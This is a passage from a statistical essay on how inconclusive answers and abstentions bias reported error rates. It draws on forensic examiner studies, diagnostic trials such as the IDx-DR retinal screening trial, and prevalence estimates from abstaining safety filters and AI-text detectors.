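Luby and Kadane try to avoid treating all inconclusives alike. They imagine two studies in which a quarter of the answers are inconclusive. In one, two of eight examiners answer "inconclusive" to everything and the others never do. In the other, all the examiners find one of four items inconclusive and reach a conclusion on the other three. It seems reasonable to blame the examiners in the first study and the choice of items in the second.

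To apply this to real data, Luby and Kadane calculate the share of inconclusive answers for each examiner and for each item. They then compare how much these shares vary:

$$r = \frac{\text{variance between examiners}}{\text{variance between examiners} + \text{variance between items}}.$$

They attribute a fraction r of the inconclusives to the examiners and count that fraction as failures:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{wrong verdicts} + r \times \text{inconclusives}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

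Examiners did not all see the same items, and some saw as few as three same-gun pairs, so the raw shares can mislead. Luby and Kadane therefore also fit a model from educational testing, in which the chance that examiner i reaches a conclusion on item j is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i + \zeta_j)}}.$$

Here θ measures the examiner's general tendency to reach a conclusion, and ζ measures how easy it is to reach one on the item. The variances of θ and ζ then replace the raw variances.

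| Pairs and examiners | r, raw | r, model | Published convention | Failure rate, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints, same finger | 6.5% | 6.7% | 7.5% | 10.6% |
| Prints, different fingers | 15.5% | 20.0% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| Bullets, same gun, made exclusions | 53% | 37% | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| Bullets, different guns, made exclusions | 74% | 87% | 0.8% | 50.7% |
| Bullets, same gun, made none | 53% | 55% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
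| Bullets, different guns, made none | 25% | 99.5% | 0.4% | 99.5% |

Fingerprint examiners mostly agreed on which pairs of prints were inconclusive, though they agreed less when the prints came from different fingers. Firearms examiners disagreed much more. For bullets from different guns, whether the answer was inconclusive depended mainly on which examiner compared them.

The model helps most where examiners saw few items. Each examiner saw about eight same-gun pairs on average. If all examiners had the same underlying tendency, chance would still produce a variance of about 0.02 between their shares, more than half of the 0.036 that Luby and Kadane observed among examiners who made exclusions. This probably explains why r falls from 53% to 37% in the model.

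The last row of the table covers the examiners who made no exclusions. They were inconclusive on nearly every different-gun pair, which left almost no variation to divide between examiners and items. The raw variances were 0.001 between examiners and 0.003 between items, which gives r = 25%. The model gives 99.5%. Luby and Kadane explain gaps between the two ratios by the different sets of items that examiners saw, but for this group I suspect the simpler reason is that there were too few definite answers to pin down the model's estimate. The failure rate for the same answers is 26% or 99.5%, depending on the calculation. Neither figure is much use, because a laboratory rule may have caused the inconclusive answers.

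The method favors examiners who abstain when their colleagues do. If every examiner followed a policy that forbade exclusions, they would all abstain on the same pairs, and the formula could attribute the abstentions to the items. Attributing an abstention to an examiner also doesn't imply that the withheld verdict would have been wrong. For this reason, Luby and Kadane call the result a failure rate. It measures how often examiners fail to reach the right answer when, by the standard of their colleagues, they might have reached it, and it doesn't estimate forced-choice error.

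Variation between examiners and items also affects the precision of ordinary error rates. The usual confidence intervals treat the 17,121 responses as independent, although they came from only 169 examiners and 744 fingerprint pairs. Hendricks and Neumann reanalysed the fingerprint study with *approximate Bayesian computation*, which simulates the experiment many times with different candidate error rates and keeps those whose simulated results resemble the real ones. This method can reproduce the study's uneven assignment of items without a formula for the dependence between answers. The estimates generally agreed with the original ones, but the intervals were much wider. The method also estimates an error risk for examiners with no recorded errors, using their other answers and their colleagues' results.

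### Items that nobody answered

Many examiners also leave items blank, and error rates omit those items too. Khan and Carriquiry examine a study of palm prints by Eldridge and colleagues, published in 2021. It enrolled 328 examiners and assigned each of them 75 pairs, of which 22 came from different palms. For the false positive rate, 143 of the examiners contributed no comparison at all. The other 185 should have made 4,070 comparisons and made 2,560, so 37% were missing, including those where the examiner judged the print to be of no value. This still counts inconclusives as answers. If they count as missing, 54% of the comparisons are missing among the 178 examiners who gave at least one definite answer. (A later paper by Khan and Carriquiry gives 46%, but that is the share answered.)

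If examiners skip the comparisons they would get wrong, the published error rate is too low. Eldridge and colleagues declined to release information about unanswered items, so Khan and Carriquiry could not test this directly. They instead asked whether the kinds of examiners who made more errors also left more items blank. Of the 197 examiners with the necessary data, 49 left over half of the 75 items unanswered, which Khan and Carriquiry defined as high nonresponse.

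They used permutation tests to check whether four characteristics that the palm-print study had linked to errors were also related to high nonresponse. For each characteristic, they randomly reassigned it among the examiners many times and counted how often its overlap with high nonresponse was at least as large as the real one. Examiners employed outside the US were 19% of the total but 29% of those with high nonresponse, and 4.9% of the random reassignments produced an overlap at least that large. For working in an unaccredited laboratory, 3.1% did. The tests showed no sign that high nonresponse was related to no longer being active in fingerprint work (46.6%) or to not having completed formal training (44.7%).

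This is weak evidence, as Khan and Carriquiry say of the first result. With four tests, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 1.25%, and neither result meets that threshold. The foreign examiners may also be the ones in unaccredited laboratories. Khan and Carriquiry's other clue is that examiners rated 910 of the items they answered as "very easy" and only 545 as "very difficult", but the test may have contained more easy items.

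They then used simulations to show what the bullet study's published summaries could conceal. They gave 173 simulated examiners 20 different-gun pairs each and removed about 17.9% of the answers, their estimate of the minimum missing from the real study. Ten examiners had error rates of 55% to 60%, and the rest had rates below 0.7%. When examiners left blank 87% of the items they would have got wrong, the remaining answers matched the real study's error rate of 0.7% and its numbers of examiners with no errors, one error and several. The error rate over all items, including those left blank, was 3.6%.

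The published summaries therefore could not rule out a rate five times as high, though that doesn't show the rate was that high. In the partial data that the bullet study's researchers later released, every false positive came from an examiner with no missing answers, and each examiner had answered either everything or half. Khan and Carriquiry acknowledge that their simulation doesn't match this. The pattern suggests that the examiners with missing answers failed to return a whole packet of bullets, which gave them much less scope to skip individual comparisons they would have got wrong.

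Participants may also differ from examiners who testify for reasons other than nonresponse. All the studies relied on volunteers. Khan and Carriquiry checked the CVs of 60 firearms experts from court records against the two entry requirements of the bullet study that they could check, AFTE membership and a public employer, and only 38% met both.

### Bayesian models of nonresponse

Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, try to estimate how much the missing answers could matter in the palm-print study. Their model is *hierarchical* because it gives each examiner a separate error probability and assumes that these probabilities come from a common distribution. The estimate for an examiner with few answers therefore depends heavily on the other examiners' answers.

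They compare three models of the false positive rate. The first uses only the items that examiners answered. The second includes the missing items but assumes that each examiner is equally likely to answer whether right or wrong. The third gives each examiner two probabilities of answering, one for items they would get right and one for items they would get wrong. If an examiner has error probability p, and answers with probability a when right and b when wrong, the chance that an unanswered item would have been wrong is

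$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)(1-a)}.$$

When a = b, this equals p, and missing answers do not bias the estimate. When b is much smaller than a, errors are concentrated among the missing items.

Khan and Carriquiry fitted each model twice to data from the 226 examiners who had answered at least one item, first counting inconclusives as correct and then as missing. Both times they treated prints of no value as missing. The table gives the estimated share of wrong answers, with 95% intervals in brackets.

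| Model | Inconclusives correct | Inconclusives missing |
|---|---|---|
| Answered items only | 0.6% (0.2–1.5) | 0.8% (0.2–1.9) |
| Answering unrelated to error | 0.5% (0.2–0.9) | 0.6% (0.2–1.1) |
| Answering related to error | 8.4% (7.2–9.7) | 28.4% (26.3–30.5) |

The paper's abstract contrasts a reported error rate of 0.4% with corrected rates of "at least 8.4%" and over 28%. The palm-print study made 12 false positives in 2,560 comparisons, or 0.5%, so the reported 0.4% seems to be a rounding error. Both corrected rates come only from the third model. The second model also accounts for missing answers, but its estimate stays close to the published rate. The 8.4% is the third model's central estimate, although the abstract presents it as a minimum. Taken at face value, the third model puts the error rate at about 18 times the rate under the published convention, or about 60 times if inconclusives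 are treated as missing.

An error rate of 8.4% implies about 418 wrong answers across the 4,972 assigned comparisons. Examiners gave only 12, so about 17% of the missing answers would have been wrong. If inconclusives are also treated as missing, the figure is about 44%. The corresponding error rates among the answers examiners gave were 0.5% and 0.7%.

The data provide very little support for the large gap in the fitted model, which has examiners answering around 60% of the items they would get right and about 1% of those they would get wrong. Since nobody observes what examiners would have concluded on the items they left unanswered, that 1% comes from the assumed shape of the distributions and from a pattern in the answered items, where all 12 false positives came from examiners who had answered most of their items. Khan and Carriquiry regard this pattern as a sign that examiners avoid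 likely errors. But by their figures, those examiners supplied at least three quarters of all the comparisons, so they had most of the opportunities to make a mistake.

A fully Bayesian fit of the third model required strong prior assumptions, because the data barely determined its parameters. Khan and Carriquiry instead fixed the common distributions at their best-fitting values, which leaves out much of the uncertainty and makes the intervals misleadingly narrow. The fitted distributions have average error probabilities of about 20% and 40%, but the final estimates are only 8.4% and 28.4%. In a model of this kind, these averages and estimates would normally be close, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ.

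The model also has no term for item difficulty. It assumes that a given examiner is equally likely to err on all 22 comparisons, and that an examiner's error rate is unrelated to their two probabilities of answering. Khan and Carriquiry believe that information about items and examiners would lower the estimates, but say they can't demonstrate this. They propose showing courts the results of both the second and third models. This is reasonable if the court understands that the two models differ only in an assumption, and that the worst-case bounds run from 0.2% to 49%, or to 64% when inconclusives are treated as missing.

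Releasing a fairly modest amount of data would test the assumption. Researchers need to know which items each examiner received and which they left blank, with anonymous labels that link the items to other examiners' answers and the examiners to their training and employment. The third model would be closer to the truth if the blank items were mostly ones that other examiners found difficult, and the second would be closer if examiners had stopped partway through.

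### Using other examiners' answers

The released data already allow a partial check on inconclusives, because several examiners saw each pair. When one examiner abstained, others often gave a verdict on the same pair. Positivity, as used in the earlier corrections, then holds for that pair, and an evaluator can estimate the withheld verdict from the verdicts the others gave.

In the palm-print study, at least one examiner was inconclusive on 117 of the 126 different-palm pairs, but fewer than 30% of those 117 pairs were inconclusive for most examiners. The 12 false positives each occurred on a separate pair, and only three of those pairs were inconclusive for most examiners. There were about 14 definite answers per pair. Averaging the error rates pair by pair, which weights every pair equally, would therefore give a false positive rate of roughly 1%. Even if each of those three errors had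 been the only definite answer on its pair, the average would be about 3%.

That is far below 28.4%. It assumes that examiners who abstained on a pair would have done no worse than those who answered, though the abstainers may well have been less able or less sure. But it uses evidence about particular items that the hierarchical model ignores, so I would put more weight on it.

Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, fit the fingerprint study's data with a model that could make this kind of adjustment more systematically. The model uses the definite answers to estimate each examiner's proficiency and each item's difficulty. Examiners who were right on 94% to 96% of those answers differed substantially in estimated proficiency, partly because some had answered harder items. For illustration, the model treats 4,907 inconclusives as missing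 completely at random. That can't be true, because examiners were inconclusive much more often on same-finger pairs, but allowing for difficulty removes at least some of the resulting bias.

The approach fails for items on which every examiner abstained. The fingerprint study had many such items, whereas few items in the bullet study drew unanimous responses. Disagreement among firearms examiners makes them look unreliable, but it also makes their withheld verdicts easier to estimate.

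Researchers could also require a definite answer. Luby and colleagues list two fingerprint studies that did not permit "inconclusive". In one, by Kellman and colleagues in 2014, 56 examiners had a false positive rate of 3% and a false negative rate of 14%. Among definite answers in the study by Ulery and colleagues, the false positive rate was about one-twentieth as high and the false negative rate was about the same. However, the two studies used different items, and the examiners in the 2014 study had only three minutes for each, which probably increased their errors.

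A less disruptive option is to ask examiners who answer "inconclusive" which way they lean. The AFTE scale already records this by dividing inconclusive answers into three categories: partial agreement, disagreement that falls short of an exclusion, and neither. In the bullet study, counting the disagreement category as exclusions improved the results on different-gun pairs by more than counting the partial agreement category as identifications improved them on same-gun pairs. Many examiners who declined to exclude a gun were evidently leaning towards the right answer.

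## Medical trials and clinics

Medical tests can also fail to give an answer. A biopsy needle may bring up no tumour cells, or a scan may be too blurred to read. The EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, advice for researchers reporting on diagnostic tests, says such results can make up as much as 40% of the total. The figure comes from *The influence of uninterpretability on the assessment of diagnostic tests*, a 1986 paper by Begg, Greenes and Iglewicz.

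Medical researchers usually report *sensitivity*, which is one minus the miss rate, and *specificity*, which is one minus the false alarm rate. Many have dropped patients without a result before calculating either.

### When dropping patients does no harm

Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, give the condition under which this is safe. Let D be the patient's true disease status, T the result the test gives or would have given, and M an indicator of whether that result is missing. If T and M are independent given D, then

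$$P(T=1 \mid D,\ M=0) = P(T=1 \mid D),$$

and the sensitivity and specificity among patients with results are the same as if every patient had one. This is the missing-at-random condition with the true class as the only recorded characteristic.

The condition allows abstention to be much more common in one class than in the other. In an example that Ma and colleagues take from the 1986 paper, X-rays of the bile ducts are unreadable more often in patients without a blockage than in those with one. That imbalance alone biases neither rate. Bias comes from differences within a class, for instance if early disease is both harder to image and easier to miss.

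Ma and colleagues warn that dropping patients without results can still bias the *positive predictive value*, the share of positive results that are correct. Suppose a quarter of patients have the disease, sensitivity is 70% and specificity is 90%. If 10% of the sick and 20% of the healthy get no result, the positive predictive value is 72.4% among patients with results, but it would be 70% if everyone got a result. The 72.4% figure applies to a patient with a positive result, while 70% describes a test that never abstains, the same distinction as between selective and forced-choice error.

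### Different kinds of missing result

Simel, Feussner and colleagues (1987), in *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, proposed that researchers expand the usual four-cell table of results to six cells, which gives the same six counts as for a safety filter. They also separated three kinds of result that are neither positive nor negative:

- An *uninterpretable* result comes from a test that did not meet minimum standards, such as a contaminated sample.
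- An *intermediate* result is evidence about the disease, but weaker evidence than a clear positive or negative.
- An *indeterminate* result leaves the probability of disease where it was, so its likelihood ratio is about 1.

The inconclusive answers in the large fingerprint and bullet studies were intermediate by these definitions, because they were two to three times as common in one true class as in the other.

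Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, found that researchers often use the three terms interchangeably. Shinkins and colleagues prefer to ask whether the test itself worked. If it didn't, the result is invalid, and repeating the test may help. Repeating the test probably won't change a valid but inconclusive result, such as a blood level in the range where sick and healthy patients overlap. The paper recommends including valid inconclusive results in the six-cell table and reporting invalid ones separately, with their causes.

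Few researchers give enough detail to do either. Shinkins and colleagues collected 22 reviews of how well diagnostic studies followed a common reporting standard. Of the 1,156 studies in those reviews, 35% adequately reported whether they had any inconclusive or missing results. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, perhaps partly because reviewers applied the standard differently.

### Intention to diagnose

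Drug trials often use *intention to treat* analysis, which keeps every patient in the group to which they were assigned, including those who stopped taking the drug. The diagnostic version, *intention to diagnose*, keeps every patient who was meant to have the test. It counts a missing result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not, so it follows the convention of counting abstentions as wrong.

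Schütz's 2013 dissertation, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, applied the rule to CT scans of the heart's arteries. It was based on a 2012 meta-analysis with Schlattmann and Dewey. The reference test was conventional angiography, in which a doctor injects dye through a catheter threaded to the heart. Of 120 eligible studies, only 26, with 2,298 patients, reported enough to calculate accuracy both with and without the unreadable scans. Including the unreadable scans lowered sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7% and the likelihood ratio of a positive scan from 9.1 to 4.4.

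Schütz concludes that intention to diagnose gives a more realistic picture of the test. Ma and colleagues disagree. They reanalysed the same 26 studies under several rules, with slightly different estimates:

| Unreadable scans | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2.0% | 12.6% |
| Counted as positive | 1.9% | 24.1% |
| Counted as negative | 8.3% | 11.0% |
| Intention to diagnose | 8.3% | 23.8% |

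These rates imply that roughly 6% of patients with narrowed arteries and 13% of those without had unreadable scans. Ma and colleagues argue that if their condition holds, this difference is harmless and the first row is the best estimate. In their simulations, leaving out the missing results gave nearly unbiased sensitivity and specificity, while the intention-to-diagnose approach understated both, often by more than a tenth.

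The simulations don't settle the matter, because Ma and colleagues generated all the missing results in a way that met the condition. Real scans may not meet it. Calcium deposits, for example, can make an artery hard to see, and a radiologist forced to read such a scan would probably make more mistakes than usual. In that case, the true forced-choice rates are somewhere between the first row and the last.

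Intention to diagnose is also a poor description of what happens to patients. A hospital following it would have to send home the sick patients with unreadable scans and treat the healthy ones as sick. If doctors instead send everyone with an unreadable scan for conventional angiography, the second row applies. The scan then misses very few sick patients, but about a quarter of patients with healthy arteries have an unnecessary invasive procedure. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, a later meta-analysis, uses intention to diagnose and more accurately calls it a worst-case scenario.

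The choice of rule for counting unreadable scans matters more in patients who are hard to scan. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025) covers candidates for a replacement heart valve, in whom 78 of 285 vessels were unreadable. Including these vessels lowered accuracy from 87% to 66% and the positive predictive value from 56% to 27%. The negative predictive value stayed at 95%, which suggests that the researchers counted the unreadable vessels as positive. If so, the figures imply that about eight of the 78 (10%) were diseased, compared with about 16% of the readable ones.

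### Counting a missing result by what happens next

Shinkins and colleagues recommend analysing a test according to how doctors will use it. Their example is a CT scan for bladder cancer that gave valid but inconclusive results for 15% of patients. Leaving those patients out gives a sensitivity of 94%, a specificity of 100% and a positive predictive value of 99%. But missing a cancer is so serious that these patients would need a camera examination of the bladder, as patients with positive scans do. Counting them as positive lowers specificity to 83% and the positive predictive value to 58%, while sensitivity rises slightly to 95%.

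The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, recommends something similar when the right grouping is unclear. In its nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the agency warns that discarding equivocal results will probably bias the estimates. One option is to report performance twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative. The FDA also asks for the number of equivocal results in each true class, and for results by site and demographic group.

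Luby and Kadane describe the FDA's option as giving lower and upper bounds on the error rate. This is correct for the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately, but neither calculation gives the best case for both. Counting unreadable heart scans as positive gives the lowest miss rate and the highest false alarm rate, and counting them as negative does the reverse. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes trade misses against false alarms in the same way.

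Under STARD, the main reporting guideline for diagnostic studies, researchers should report how they handled indeterminate results, but they may choose the method. The EQUATOR Network gives an example from a study of appendicitis that counted every indeterminate result as an error. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for AI with 40 items, 14 of them new. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, the additions cover matters such as the origin of the data, labelling, external evaluation and fairness. A checklist filed with *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol, lists four older items that STARD-AI revised. The item on indeterminate results isn't among them, so it appears unchanged. A study could satisfy it with one sentence saying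 that it excluded the images the software rejected.

### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and treatment works best if doctors find the damage early. The program IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient has more than mild disease, without a doctor reading the images. It first checks the quality of the photographs and gives no result if they are too poor.

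*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on patients with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. The manufacturer funded the trial, and the FDA authorized the system partly based on its results. Clinic staff with no experience in eye photography took the images after four hours of training. If the system rejected their images, they could make up to three attempts, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and make up to three more.

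Every patient was also meant to have a second set of photographs, taken by a certified photographer with a different camera. Three expert readers graded these without seeing the program's output. Of the 900 patients who enrolled, 892 completed all the procedures and 852 received a reference grading. The program gave a result for 819 of the 852, or 96.1%.

| | "Detected" | No result | "Not detected" |
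|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 10 | 25 |
| Mild or no disease | 65 | 23 | 556 |

The main analysis leaves out the 33 patients without a result. It gives a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, after small statistical adjustments, including one for the deliberate recruitment of higher-risk patients partway through. The raw counts allow a comparison of three ways to treat the 33:

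| Patients without a result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Intention to diagnose | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| Referred to an eye specialist | 88.0% | 86.3% |

Under intention to diagnose, sensitivity falls below the trial's 85% target but stays clearly above the 75% that the formal test had to rule out. The last row is closest to the approved use. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, says that staff must immediately retest or refer any patient without a result. If specialists find the disease in all ten sick patients, the program's abstentions cause some unnecessary referrals but no missed cases.

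Abràmoff and colleagues report a worst case in which the program was wrong about all 40 patients who had no reference grading, which lowers sensitivity to 80.7%. If the ten sick patients with rejected images also counted as misses, sensitivity would fall to about 77%, with a 95% interval from roughly 72% to 83%, and the trial could no longer rule out a sensitivity of 75%. Making both assumptions is very pessimistic, but calling the reported figure a worst case is misleading because it omits the program's own abstentions.

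Because the reference photographs came from another camera, the trial could measure how common disease was among patients whose images the program rejected. It was 10 out of 33, or 30%, compared with 24% among the rest. Abràmoff and colleagues call these rates comparable, but with only 33 patients the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%. (The FDA's summary gives 10 out of 38 in one place and uses the smaller total in another.)

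### Who gets no result

The trial's demographic table makes it possible to calculate how often different kinds of patient dropped out of the analysis.

| Group | Patients | Not analysable |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 604 | 6.3% |
| 65 or over | 288 | 12.2% |
| White | 557 | 6.1% |
| Black | 265 | 12.8% |
| Clear or artificial lens | 772 | 4.9% |
| Cloudy lens, or lens that could not be graded | 120 | 29.2% |

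Abràmoff and colleagues report a significant difference for the lens but not for mean age or race. However, simple tests on the counts give p-values of about 0.003 when comparing patients over and under 65, and about 0.001 when comparing Black and white patients. Their analysis may have missed these differences because it compared average ages, and perhaps because it tested all racial categories together, including several with only a few patients.

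The table doesn't show that the program itself treats these groups differently. Of the 73 patients who could not be analysed, 40 lacked a reference grading, and the program rejected only 33. Cataracts, which cloud the lens and are more common in older people, probably explain much of the difference by age. The difference by race could come from one or two sites with more Black patients and poorer photographs. A table of the 33 rejections by site, age and race would help separate these explanations.

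The trial found no significant effect of race on sensitivity or specificity, but Black patients were twice as likely as white patients to drop out of the analysis. An evaluator who checked only sensitivity and specificity would miss this difference and conclude that the program served both groups equally well.

The site and camera can affect whether an image is usable as much as the patient does. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that, in research at Temple University in Philadelphia, photographs from nine primary care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* explains that the successor to IDx-DR works with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and a narrower view. Taking fewer images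 leaves fewer chances for a rejection, but each image may be harder to grade, so the original 96.1% may no longer apply.

### Clinics in Thailand

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were using a Google program for the same disease. This program also rejected photographs below a quality threshold, which excluded more than a fifth of all photographs, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

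The developers had trained the program on high-quality images, but nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poorly lit rooms. Internet connections were slow, so each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. Staff told patients with rejected images to come back another time, which was difficult for people who couldn't easily take another day off work or make the trip again.

The contrast with the American trial is smaller than it looks. The Thai figure is a share of images, while the 3.9% in the IDx-DR trial is the share of patients who still had no result after as many as six attempts. Only 64.7% of the American patients succeeded on the first attempt, so without retries IDx-DR would have given no result for more than a third of them. Eye drops were needed for 23.6%. Much of the difference may therefore come from how much time staff had to retry, though the two programs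 also had different thresholds. The 96% success rate a manufacturer might quote depends on the clinic's retries as well as the software.

Lowering the quality threshold would give more Thai patients a result, but Beede and colleagues studied how nurses worked with the program, and their observations can't show how accurate those extra results would be. A later trial in Thailand, reported in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), enrolled only patients whose retinas could be photographed. Such a rule can exclude some of the hardest patients before anyone counts abstentions.

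### What a reference test for every patient adds

Retinal benchmarks often take their correct answers from experts who read the same photographs as the software. A photograph that is too blurred for the software may also be too blurred for the experts, leaving the benchmark with no correct answer for it. A trial with a separate reference test avoids this problem. Abràmoff and colleagues had such a test, so they could report the disease rate among the 33 rejected patients.

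A separate test also makes the other error rates more believable. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set whose correct answers came from the same images that the software analysed. In the trial, the miss rate was about four times as high. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute this partly to the reference photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina, and partly to the lower quality of the images that clinic staff took. Even with the reference photographs, experts identified only six of the 19 patients in whom a different kind of scan found swelling at the centre of the retina.

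In either kind of study, researchers can learn what happens after a referral only by following the patients. The IDx-DR trial did everything in one visit, so it shows what a specialist could have found in the rejected patients, but not how many of them would have gone to see one. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend.

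Attendance at follow-up appointments matters most where the software rejects many patients. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients with the disease and its software rejects 200 of them. If half of the rejected patients never see a specialist, 100 go undiagnosed. At the IDx-DR trial's miss rate of 12.6%, the software would miss about 101 of the other 800. Halving the miss rate would help about as many patients as getting a specialist to see half of the 100 rejected patients who would otherwise not see one.

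## Field measurement: estimating how common a class is from an abstaining detector

Operators also run detectors on unlabelled traffic to estimate how much of it is harmful or AI-written. The share of all inputs that belong to a class is its *prevalence*. Abstentions can badly distort this estimate, but they are easier to handle here than when estimating forced-choice error, because the evaluator doesn't need to know what the withheld verdicts would have been.

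### Correcting the flag rate

Suppose a filter flags a share s of harmful inputs and a share f of harmless ones, and π is the prevalence of harmful inputs. The share of all inputs that it flags is then

$$p = \pi s + (1-\pi) f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{p - f}{s - f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Machine-learning researchers call it Adjusted Count. As *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) explains, the method assumes that s and f are the same in the new traffic as in the labelled data used to measure them.

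The correction is unreliable when s and f are close. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested detectors of AI-written text on Kazakh. One detector flagged nothing, so the formula would divide by zero. Another, Fakespot, flagged 35.2% of machine passages and 25.5% of human ones, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate by about ten points. Fakespot flagged 33.3% of the human-written student essays, and correcting that figure with the overall false alarm rate of 25.5% would give an estimate that 80% of those essays were AI-written.

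If the flag rate is lower than the false alarm rate f, the estimate is negative, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls meaningless as a prevalence. Researchers often replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when correcting a language-model judge's verdicts. A slightly negative estimate may just be sampling error, but a clearly negative one means that the false alarm rate is wrong for this traffic, and replacing it with zero hides that problem.

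### Adding abstentions

The same correction works for a filter that abstains, provided that abstentions stay in the denominator of every rate. Suppose an evaluator has measured these rates on labelled transcripts, where the top row is the filter's record in language B:

| | Flagged | Abstention | Labelled "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts | 36.8% | 60% | 3.2% |
| Harmless transcripts | 2% | 10% | 88% |

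If 10% of the next 10,000 transcripts are harmful, the filter will flag about 548 and abstain on about 1,500. The correction gives (5.48 − 2) / (36.8 − 2) = 10%, the true rate.

Dropping the abstentions leaves 8,500 transcripts, of which only 400, or 4.7%, are harmful. If the evaluator also drops abstentions from the labelled data, s becomes 92%, f becomes 2.2%, and the correction returns 4.7%. This is the correct prevalence among transcripts with verdicts, but the operator wanted the prevalence among all transcripts. *Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing* (2022) notes the same problem in medical tests with an indeterminate class. Combining the flag rate for all traffic with a vendor's selective error rates gives an even worse estimate of 3.6%. Dropping abstentions gives the right prevalence only if they are equally common in both classes.

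Of the 1,500 abstentions, 600 are harmful, or 40%. An abstention is therefore evidence of harm, with a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{P(\text{abstention} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{abstention} \mid \text{harmless})} = \frac{60\%}{10\%} = 6.$$

Before seeing the filter's output, the odds that a transcript is harmful are 1 to 9. An abstention multiplies these odds by 6, giving 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 18.4 and raises the probability to 67%. A flagged transcript is more likely to be harmful than one on which the filter abstains, but the abstentions contain more harmful transcripts in total (600, against 368 among the flags).

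The ratio can differ between sources. In language A, the filter abstains on only 5% of harmful transcripts. If it abstains on 10% of harmless ones there too, the ratio is 0.5, and an abstention is mild evidence that a transcript is harmless.

### Using abstentions to check the calibration

The abstention rate also gives a separate estimate of prevalence. If a is the share of all inputs on which the filter abstains, and u₁ and u₀ are its abstention rates on harmful and harmless inputs, then

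$$\pi = \frac{a - u_0}{u_1 - u_0}.$$

In the example, this is (15 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 10%, in agreement with the estimate from flags. (The share labelled "harmless" adds nothing new, because the three shares must sum to 100%.)

Suppose the operator applies the filter to a new source that also has 10% harmful transcripts, but whose language is harder to classify, so the filter abstains on 20% of the harmless ones. The overall abstention rate rises to 24%. The flag rate still gives an estimate of 10% harmful, but the abstention rate gives 28%. A disagreement this large shows that at least one of the measured rates doesn't apply to the new source, although it doesn't show which.

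Agreement between the two equations is less informative than disagreement. If 20% of transcripts were harmful, and the filter flagged 19.4% of them and abstained on 35%, the overall flag and abstention rates would be the same as in the original example. Both equations would still estimate that 10% of transcripts were harmful, half the true figure.

Even when the rates carry over, they are uncertain. With 1,000 labelled transcripts in each class and 10,000 unlabelled ones, the estimate from flags has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. Most of this margin comes from uncertainty about the 2% false alarm rate, which applies to the 90% of traffic that is harmless. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* accounts for this uncertainty by redrawing both the judge's error rates and the sample of papers 10,000 times.

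### AI-written web pages

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 23.6% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web taken since January 2019. Very little AI text was online before 2022, so they could treat nearly all the detector's flags on pages from before then as false alarms.

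The study used two detectors, Binoculars and an open model from the company Pangram. Both detectors' thresholds gave a 1% false alarm rate on benchmark text, but the rates on real pages were higher and varied widely.

| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| English only, .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
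| English only, .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English only, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

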